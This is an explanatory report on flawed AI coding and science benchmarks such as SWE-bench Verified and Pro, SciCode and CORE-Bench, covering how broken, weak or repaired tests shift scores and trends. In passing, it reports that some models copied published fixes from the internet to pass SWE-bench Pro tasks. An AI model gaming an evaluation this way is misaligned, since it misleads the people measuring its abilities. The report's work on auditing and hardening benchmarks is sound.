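Both audits concentrated on tasks that models had struggled to solve. In February, the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and the July filter used failed attempts as evidence. Such tasks are much more likely than others to have unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of those submissions solved. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 59.4% figure to the other 362 tasks in Verified, although some of them are probably broken too.

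Audits that start from failures can also easily miss wrong solutions that pass. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined passing runs on five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. If many passing solutions to apparently sound tasks are wrong, the *p* in the formula overstates what models can do.

The judgments are uncertain. The engineers found 49 more broken tasks in Pro than the agents and researcher did. When the agents had assigned a task to one of the four groups, the engineers' judgment overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. Dan and colleagues' own audits of Pro flagged 200 tasks, but their engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them.

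The 82 broken tasks in Verified had also passed OpenAI's strict screening in 2024. Watkins said that faults are much easier to find when reviewers can see a strong model's best attempt, and believed that the 2026 reviewers could. Seeing these attempts probably helped them catch real faults that the earlier reviewers had missed, but it could also have made them more willing to blame the test when a plausible solution failed.

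Epoch AI's earlier estimate for Verified was much lower. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions at the time had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved.

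The small sample does not fully explain the gap between the two estimates. Epoch found 14 invalid tasks out of 40, which gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%, below OpenAI's 59.4%. Epoch's tasks should also have been more likely to be invalid, because none of the five systems had solved them.

The gap probably exists because Brand and Denain missed faults that OpenAI found with at least six engineers per task. They don't seem to have used a more lenient standard. They described their criteria as very strict; for example, they counted a task as faulty because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu's scale, by contrast, treats tests of closely related inputs as fair. Epoch's SWE-bench Verified page still gives the 5–10% estimate, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

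How much models appear to have improved on Verified depends on which estimate is used. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original authors put the realistic ceiling at 87% to 95%, which also implies fewer broken tasks than OpenAI found. If 10% of tasks are broken and models pass none of them, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% means that the failure rate on sound tasks fell by 40%, from 16.8% to 10.1%. Using OpenAI's count, it fell by 69%. If 23% are broken, as Aggarwal and Hu found, passing every sound task gives a score of only about 77%, so a model that scores 80.9% must have passed at least 18% of the broken tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's count and OpenAI's are better supported than Epoch's, so *b* is probably between 16% and 23%.

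OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models these benchmarks rank. The Decoder pointed out in February that dropping a contaminated benchmark might help OpenAI, because contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI trailed on Pro, the benchmark it was recommending. Latent Space noted that even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher on it than OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

The July decision suited OpenAI better. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that it came as the company released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Codex with the earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro in a coding-agent index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with another benchmark in mid-June because some models copied solutions. The change raised Codex's overall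 score from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Groups outside OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University flagged 35% of its public tasks, though they could not measure how often their method wrongly flags tasks there. Scale AI had an interest in defending its benchmark, but it worked with Reflection AI to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks. In about half of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the computing environment.

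## Stricter tests and lower scores

Weak tests raise scores, unlike most of the faults OpenAI found in its audits. When researchers strengthen the tests, scores fall even if the models stay the same.

### HumanEval+ and MBPP+

HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, were widely used coding benchmarks before SWE-bench. Their tasks are much smaller than SWE-bench's. In HumanEval, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a short description, and writes the rest of the function. HumanEval has 164 tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each, and MBPP has 974 tasks with three tests each.

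In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed how HumanEval's tests can miss errors. One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then turned the result into a set, a Python type that does not keep its elements in order. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests for the task but failed when the researchers tried it with 6, 8 and 1 in both lists.

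The EvalPlus project generates additional tests automatically. ChatGPT reads a task's reference solution and some existing inputs, then proposes about 30 new inputs that might expose errors. A program makes about 1,000 more through small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus then runs the reference solution and the model's solution on every input, and any difference in output counts as a failure. For 83 tasks, the researchers also wrote down conditions that an input must meet, so that no solution fails because of an input the task doesn't allow. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task.

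The method works only if the reference solutions are correct, and Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's. One function for checking dates rejected December 31, 1999, because its author had left out a pair of brackets. The researchers rewrote the reference solutions and then graded 26 models' answers with the old and new tests. These are some of the results with one answer per task:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Points lost |
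|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 9.1 |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 |

Two openly available models, WizardCoder and Phind, moved ahead of ChatGPT on the stricter tests. This is weak evidence that they were better, since WizardCoder's lead was only two tasks. The researchers also averaged results over many randomly varied answers to each task. On that measure, the ranking was the same under both sets of tests, with Phind ahead of ChatGPT and WizardCoder behind it.

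EvalPlus also added tests to MBPP. Scores fell on the first version of MBPP+, which had 399 tasks and 35 times as many tests as the original. According to EvalPlus's change log, the next version, 0.2.0, removed 21 tasks in April 2024 because they had wrong tests inherited from MBPP, leaving 378. EvalPlus told users to expect pass rates about four points higher, partly because it had also improved the way the software checks answers.

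### UTBoost

New tests are harder to write for SWE-bench because they have to fit into a large codebase. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write them. The model reads the issue, the hidden tests and an outline of the repository, then picks three files where new tests might belong. It narrows the choice to specific functions and then to specific lines. It then writes 61 sets of tests for that location, most of them with a high randomness setting so that they vary.

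The researchers ran the new tests on the reference patch and on every submitted patch that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

One such task, from the charting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test has gaps in both the *x* and *y* values, and GPT-4o added a test with a gap only in *x*. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from *x* and *y* separately. In the new test, this left two lists of different lengths and caused an error.

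The researchers found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Lite contains 23 of them and Verified contains 26, so 13 are in both. The new tests rejected 170 patches on Lite and 92 on Verified.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the verifier's log parser, the code that picks out test names and results from the log. It read each test's entry as a single line. In the task django-13710, one test's entry ran over two lines, and the parser recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Their corrected parser searches earlier lines until it finds text in the format of a test name. Using it changed the lists of required tests for 164 tasks in Lite and 271 in Verified, more than half of each benchmark. With the corrected lists, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified no longer passed.

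The new tests and the corrected parser rejected 176 patches on Lite and 169 on Verified, or 345 in all. Some patches were rejected for both reasons. Nearly half of the rejections on Verified came from correcting the parser, not from the new tests.

These corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24.4%). Scores fell only slightly, by an average of 1.3 points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified, and no entry on Verified lost more than 1.6. Ranks changed because many entries were almost tied. For example, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with an agent called devlo, which had started at 54.2%. Scores on Verified can vary by more than that between two runs of the same system, so the new order is hardly more reliable than the old one.

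### How many accepted patches are wrong

UTBoost catches only the errors that its own tests trigger, so its count is closer to a minimum than to a full estimate. Other methods have found many more errors.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches from GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold on the full SWE-bench. Three of the researchers compared each patch by hand with the reference patch. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch.

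Removing these 78 patches lowers the system's score by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers reported a much larger fall, from 12.47% to 3.97%, because they also removed 82 patches whose solution appeared in the issue or its comments, and 35 whose logs did not show that every test had passed. On Verified, they judged 25 of the 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. Removing those lowers the score by 5 points.

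Reviewers who only read patches can mistake an unfamiliar solution for a wrong one. Aleithan and colleagues give GPT-4's patch for a Django task as one example of an incorrect fix. The task calls for a way to go through an ordered set backwards. They write that the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary in which the set is stored, while GPT-4's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys. But in Python, reversing a dictionary means going through its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, do the same thing.

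Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for errors by running 877 passing patches that three agents had written for tasks in Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers first ran the rest of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that the reference patch did not, and removing them lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. This correction is the best supported because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

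Next, they showed GPT-4o mini the model's patch and the reference patch and asked it for tests that one patch would pass and the other would fail. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. Counting all of these patches as wrong would lower scores by 17.3 points on average. But a difference in behavior isn't necessarily an error, because an issue rarely specifies everything a fix should do, and the reference patch is only one way to fill in the rest.

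In matplotlib-25311, for example, a user cannot save a figure because its canvas cannot be stored. An agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is reloaded, while the reference patch keeps the canvas accessible. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is correct. In other cases, the new test uses an input for which the program has no defined behavior, or the reference patch includes a change unrelated to the issue.

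Some differences do reveal errors. In a SymPy task, the software wrongly rejects ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting is off. The agent's patch skips the check whenever that setting is off, so the software now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. They then applied the share judged wrong to all such patches and added the patches that only the projects' own tests had caught. They estimated from this that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by 6.4 points. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the figures would be about 31% and 18 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions, so better tests alone would not remove it.

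The largest correction comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to UTBoost with the same lead author. GPT-5 wrote tests for lines of code that the reference patch affects. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that could pass the existing tests, and more tests to catch them. The researchers re-graded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions to Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

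| Method | Submissions to Verified | Passing patches judged wrong | Average effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 45 | about 2% | 0.8 points |
| Wang and colleagues, all of the project's tests | 3 | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, with comparison of behavior | 3 | 11% | 6.4 |
| SWE-Bench+, manual review | 1 | 22% | 5.0 |
| SWE-ABS | 30 | 19.8% | 14.6 |

Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejects may be correct. The researchers counted 53 tasks, out of 500, whose new tests required details specific to the reference patch. They loosened these tests before calculating the final scores. If they had left the 53 tasks out of the re-grading, the average drop would have been 11.2 points.

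Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. In one Django task, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone has entered the password as a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues summarize the issue as a request for a different way of passing the password to another program, with no mention of numbers.

By contrast, when Aggarwal and Hu loosened Verified's overly strict tests, each of the top 30 submissions gained 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points. SWE-ABS's stricter tests lowered the scores of its top 30 by 10.6 to 18.4 points. The two groups of submissions are not identical and nobody has applied both corrections together, but the corrections would partly cancel out. The net error in score levels is therefore probably smaller than SWE-ABS alone suggests.

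### Whether the trend changes too

If stricter tests took the same number of points from every model, a trend line would move down without changing its slope. But a stronger model has more passes to lose. If a share *w* of a model's passes is wrong, then

corrected score = (1 − *w*) × original score

If *w* is the same for all models, every gain shrinks by that share. For example, when *w* is 20%, a gain of 50 points becomes 40. If *w* is smaller for stronger models, gains shrink less and can even grow.

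Yu, Cao and colleagues provide the best data on this, because they also re-graded 29 models that had all run in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original tests | Stricter tests | Points lost | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 12.8 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0 | 29% |
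| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 16.4 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 15.0 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 22% |

The stricter tests reduce measured progress across the full range of models, but not among the stronger ones. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 tested here date from about a year apart, and the gain between them falls from 51.2 points to 41.2, or by about a fifth. The 14 models that originally scored about 60% or more lost between 15 and 19 points each, and the best of them lost no more than the others. The gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 is 9.4 points under either set of tests, and the gain from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 grows from 9.6 points to 12.2.

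Single comparisons can change much more. The coding company Warp submitted one agent in June 2025 and another in September. The second scored 4.8 points higher than the first under the original tests and 9.8 points higher under the stricter ones. The total gain across three successive versions of another agent, TRAE, fell only from 8.2 points to 8.0 under the stricter tests.

A second test of the slope relies on human reviewers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, they decided whether they would accept it. They accepted only 68% of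 the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24.2 points lower than with the automated tests. They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 and could be due to chance. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that held the record at their release. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, scores based on the maintainers' reviews rose faster than the automated ones. METR calls the evidence on this difference in growth weak. The maintainers also rejected some working patches for poor style, so weak tests do not explain the whole 24-point gap.

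Neither study includes models released after 2025, so neither shows how stricter tests would affect the scores of late-2026 models, which pass up to 97% of the tasks in Verified.

### Whether published scores include the corrections

Most published scores have not been updated to reflect stricter tests. At the end of 2025, the Verified leaderboard still counted patches that UTBoost's tests reject. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 105 of them among the top 30 submissions. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu were still using leaderboard results based on the original tests. Scores in company announcements, such as GPT-5's 74.9%, also come from those tests. One exception is SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose makers dropped some tasks because of weak tests.

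As a result, the published trend on Verified shows no drop caused by stricter tests. If the maintainers had adopted the SWE-ABS tests and kept the benchmark's name, Claude Opus 4.5 would have entered the leaderboard at 58.0%, just below the 58.4% that OpenAI's older o3 had received under the original tests. EvalPlus avoided this confusion by giving its stricter benchmarks new names and listing each model's scores under both the old and new tests.

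## Repaired tasks and higher scores

A benchmark that rejects correct answers understates what models can do, and repairing it raises their scores. Stricter tests lowered models' scores on Verified by up to 19 points, but repairs can raise scores by far more. In August 2026, four researchers in China corrected SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, and ran twelve models on the old and new versions. Scores were 29 to 40 percentage points higher on the corrected version.

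### A wrong answer key in SciCode

SciCode takes its problems from research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each main problem has several subproblems, and the model writes a Python function for each one. The verifier usually checks whether the function's output matches a stored answer to within a small tolerance. A model's two scores are the percentage of subproblems it passes and the percentage of main problems in which it passes every subproblem.

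In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 test problems by redoing the science behind each one and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem, on focusing a laser beam, because its description does not determine a single answer and no method reproduces the stored one. They corrected the other 262 defects. The revised benchmark has 64 problems with 287 scored subproblems.

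Problem 57 contains a typical defect. The model has to calculate the energy levels of a harmonic oscillator, the quantum version of a mass on a spring, whose energy can take only certain values. The program solves the oscillator's equation for a series of trial energies and counts how often each solution crosses zero. The count changes when the trial energy passes an allowed value, so an allowed value lies between two neighboring trial energies with different counts. A careful programmer would then narrow the gap by testing energies in between. For the lowest level, this gives 1.0, the exact answer in the problem's units.

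The stored answer was 1.0289, the first trial energy at which the count had changed. The solver had no instruction to stop there, and the verifier rejected the more accurate answer.

Unstated conventions of this kind were the largest group, with 77 cases. In another 33, a formula, sign or definition was wrong. A further 22 tests depended on particular random numbers or on one exact calculation scheme, and 13 had tolerances that were too tight. Some defects were easy to spot, such as in the four or more problems that gave the charge of the electron as "× 10⁻¹⁹" with the number in front missing.

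Of the 262 defects, the researchers counted 192 that could cause a correct answer to fail, 8 weak tests and 62 that made no difference to grading. Recognizing 150 of the 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. These counts are approximate. The 192 include a test in problem 21 that should have been counted as weak, because the researchers say it accepted a function that always returned zero. Instructions in problem 11 are counted among the 62, but they did not specify whether to number items from 0 or from 1, which could have caused a correct solution to fail.

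### How one bad subproblem fails a whole problem

The 192 defects affected 54% of the subproblems and 91% of the main problems (58 of 64). A main problem counts as solved only if every subproblem passes, so one wrong stored answer is enough to fail the whole problem.

Errors also spread from one subproblem to the next. In Problem 13, which simulates an electromagnetic field, the stored answer for subproblem 9 gave one component of the field the wrong symmetry under reflection. Subproblem 10 uses that result to move the field forward in time, so its stored answer was wrong in the same component. Correcting the symmetry led Hu and colleagues to re-examine the problem and redesign the tests for six later subproblems.

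All-or-nothing scoring strongly magnifies such faults, as a rough calculation shows. The average problem has about 4.5 scored subproblems. If a model passes each with probability *s*, independently, it solves the main problem with probability *s*^4.5. Raising *s* from 60% to 95%, a gain of 35 points, then raises the main-problem score from 10% to 79%, a gain of 69 points.

The matched re-run showed the same magnification. Hu and colleagues gave the models the same expert-written scientific background for each problem and used the same grading software for both versions. Here are eight of the twelve models:

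| Model | Subproblems, old | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, old | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
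| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Across all twelve models, subproblem scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and main-problem scores rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Most of these scores come from single runs. The comparison is less exact for two DeepSeek preview models, because their corrected scores are averages of three runs on an earlier version of the grading setup.

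### The plateau at 60%

In July 2026, progress on SciCode seemed to have stalled. Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard with 60% of subproblems solved, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 with 59% each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

The re-run explains why scores stopped near 60%. Each model's old subproblem score was between 54% and 68% of its corrected score. If that ratio held, a model that solved every subproblem would have scored only 54% to 68% on the old version.

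This limit varies because models sometimes happened to give the answer that a faulty test required. Kimi K3 passed 173 subproblems on the old version, but only 132 subproblems in that version were free of defects that could fail a correct answer, so at least 41 of its passes were on defective subproblems.

If the same ratio held for older models, a 10-point gain on the old version would correspond to roughly 15 to 18 points on the corrected one, and the published trend would have understated progress. This is untested because Hu and colleagues re-ran only recent models.

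The corrected version does not spread the models much further apart. The gap between the best and worst of the twelve fell from 15.0 to 14.6 points on subproblems and grew from 17 to 23 points on main problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points on subproblems but shrank from two main problems to one. Scores no longer plateau at 60%, but Sol now fails only 5 subproblems and GPT-5.5 fails 14, so the benchmark has little room left to measure further improvement in this setting.

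The models' ranking changed more. Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on subproblems, going from 2 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the old version to 9 points behind on the corrected one. On main problems, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth, but this is weaker evidence because it had originally led Claude Opus 4.8 by only one problem.

SciCode's defects also affected the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number for each model. Version 4.1 of the index gave SciCode a weight of 8%. If Artificial Analysis had used the corrected subproblem scores, the twelve models would have gained between 2.3 and 3.2 index points. Most of that gain is common to all twelve, so comparisons between them would have changed less. GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained 0.9 points more than Kimi K3, a difference that matters only if two models are almost tied.

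### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Hu and colleagues could often correct a stored answer by redoing the calculation. That does not work for SWE-Bench Pro, where a task can have many valid solutions and the tests come from the project's own developers. Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests fixed and repaired the instructions.

They first repaired the software environments of 40 tasks, then ran an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised these and audited them again until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two further audits by AI agents then looked for the faults that remained:

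- In one, an agent compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the reference patch without running any code. It flagged 161 tasks.
- In the other, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds. A language model read the failed runs and decided whether the model or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the agent that only read the files had missed.

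Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers checked every flag, each in a programming language they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were repaired, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were discarded. A final review of the whole benchmark added many smaller edits, which brought the number of repaired tasks to 391.

The engineers' rule was that an instruction has to mention every new behavior the hidden tests look for, but not how the reference patch achieves it. They never changed a test to suit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. They also never rewrote an instruction to match a wrong test, and normally discarded the task instead. They edited only one hidden test, in a task from the access-control software Teleport, and made it stricter.

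For each edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original instruction, if the program cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Models did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. The reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step that was missing from the original instruction and is included in the new one. No run had passed before the repair, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on this task passed afterwards.

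This table lists the faults by type and shows which way each type pushes scores:

| Main fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the verifier or software environment | Mostly lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
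| Weak tests | Mostly raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The rule about tests explains why nearly all tasks with weak tests disappeared. In one task from the software tool flipt, the tests covered only the error cases of a new storage feature, so a version that never stored anything passed. The engineers did not write the missing tests, so they had to discard the task.

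On the 642 remaining tasks, the eleven systems tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 about six. None of the tasks is impossible, since at least one system solved each.

Dan and colleagues do not publish a full set of scores for the same systems on the old and new versions, so the size of the revision's overall effect is unknown, but we can calculate the largest effect that discarding tasks could have. The record on the old version in July was 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. Removing the 89 discarded tasks would raise that system's score to 91.4% (587 of 642) if it had failed them all, and lower it to 77.6% if it had passed them all. Scores in the high nineties must therefore also reflect the repairs, better models or both. V2 also blocks internet access, which lowers the scores of models that had been copying fixes.

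The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration tested on the old version had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Those 15 tasks are worth 2.3 points on the new version. These 27 are a small part of the 167 tasks whose instructions changed, and Dan and colleagues do not explain how they chose them, so all the edits together could have a quite different effect.

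### CORE-Bench and flaws that weaker agents never reach

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the paper's code and data. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the benchmark in a scaffold built on Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who submitted the scaffold, had found grading errors. The benchmark's makers checked the answers by hand, accepted the model's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. After these corrections, the score was 95%.

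Several of these errors came from the way the makers had set the range of acceptable answers. They had run each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the results, *n* is the number of runs, and *t* is about 4.3 for three runs. If the results are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the verifier accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if the code gives the same number every time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The verifier then rejects an answer that differs only in the last decimal place, which can happen when the same calculation runs on a different computer.

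Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for the top system, which scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after the check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place, has an automatic score of 62.2%. The gap between the two systems is 16 points when both are graded automatically, but 33 points when the top system's corrected score is used.

In June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, released a corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1. They used language models to search records of the agents' work for suspicious passes and failures, and then inspected the flagged tasks by hand. Of the 45 original tasks, 15 had errors:

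- In seven, the grading rejected valid answers. One paper's accuracy appeared rounded in a figure and unrounded in a text file, and the answer key accepted only the rounded number.
- Four were unsolvable, for example because data had disappeared from the internet.
- Three had unclear or faulty questions.
- One had a wrong answer key. The question asked for the highest value on an axis, and the key gave the lowest.

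Nadgir and colleagues also found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, an agent could answer one question by counting rows in a data file. Four of the 20 tasks also had errors. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, for a total of 39. Only 14 of the 39 are unedited original tasks.

Fairer grading raises scores, while removing shortcuts lowers them. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on v1.1, between its automatic and hand-checked scores on the old version. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark makers' own scaffold, the same model rose from 42% to 82.1%. The gap between the two scaffolds fell from 36 points to 8. These were new runs on a mostly different set of tasks, so the change in the benchmark is only one possible cause. With 39 tasks, the 95% interval around 82.1% runs from 67% to 91%.

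Nadgir and colleagues argue that many of these flaws were hard to find earlier because agents were too weak to reach them. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%. They often got stuck installing software packages with conflicting versions, so they rarely produced a correct answer for the verifier to reject. For one task, the makers had run the code three times and got the same answer in every run. They discovered the result was partly random only after several agents had failed without making a visible mistake.

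SWE-Bench Pro gives this argument some support, because reading strong models' failed attempts revealed 39 possibly faulty tasks that reading the task files had missed. But the argument does not apply to every flaw. Anyone checking SciCode's instructions could have noticed the missing digits in the electron's charge, and a specialist could have found the wrong formulas without seeing any model's attempts.

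If only strong agents reach a flaw in a task, it lowers new models' scores but not old ones', so the published trend flattens as models improve. If maintainers then correct only the newest results, as they did on the CORE-Bench leaderboard, the trend jumps. Re-grading the old entries would show how much of the jump comes from better models.

### Whether repairs make tasks easier

Scores could also rise after a repair because the new instructions give hints. Hu and colleagues tested part of this objection by regrading the models' old answers with the corrected tests. The models wrote those answers before the instructions changed, so hints could not have helped them.

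| Model | Old answers, old grading | Old answers, corrected grading | New answers, corrected grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

The numbers are counts of subproblems passed, out of 287. Corrected grading alone accounts for 20% to 35% of each model's gain, or 8 to 14 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the effect of corrected grading, because some corrections changed the required form of a function, which made old answers in the old form fail automatically.

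The remaining 25 to 31 points appeared only when the models wrote new answers from the corrected instructions. Hu and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of the new instructions from chance variation between runs. But chance is as likely to lower a score as to raise it and could not plausibly add more than 70 subproblems for all four models, so the new instructions must explain most of the rise.

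Whether the corrected instructions helped unfairly depends on what they added. Problem 74 requires splitting a matrix into two factors in a standard way. Two sign conventions for the last column are equally valid. The corrected instructions specify one of them, which removes a guess without making the mathematics easier.

Problem 55 is less clear-cut. In one of its subproblems, the model must find a peak in a spectrum. The old instructions left most of the method open, while the new ones specify the number of intervals, the library function and how close the peak must be to the expected position. The model no longer has to design the method itself, so the new score does not show that it can. The old version did not measure that skill properly either, because it could mark a sound design wrong for differing from the stored one.

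Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in some other repairs by changing the test without prescribing a method. For example, the old test for a simulation of the helium atom required a particular sequence of random numbers. The new one accepts any simulation whose average energy is close enough to the known value.

The models also did worse without the expert-written background. GPT-5.5's subproblem score fell from 95.1% to 82.6%, and its main-problem score from 90.6% to 65.6%. The corrected instructions evidently do not reveal the full solutions. This is only partial evidence against the objection, because some of the corrections are in the background text and were removed with it.

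Engineers made some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 harder by removing solution details from 18 instructions. One instruction, for the email program Tutanota, had specified the function and the block of code to change. The new version describes only which error the program should report. Most of the 119 repairs for missing requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

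The blind check offers limited protection against hints because it tests whether an instruction contains enough information to solve the task, not whether it contains more than necessary. An instruction that spelled out the whole reference patch would pass easily. To keep hints out, the engineers rely on their rule of describing behavior and not implementation, which takes judgment to apply.

The teams' other safeguards have similar limits. A second expert tried to refute every SciCode correction, and the researchers published each change with its reason. But all the reviewers were authors of the study, so no independent expert has confirmed the corrections. Nadgir and colleagues mostly changed the grading or removed tasks, which makes hints less likely but could make the grading too lenient. For one question, they now accept any of three p-values because all three appear in the paper's results.

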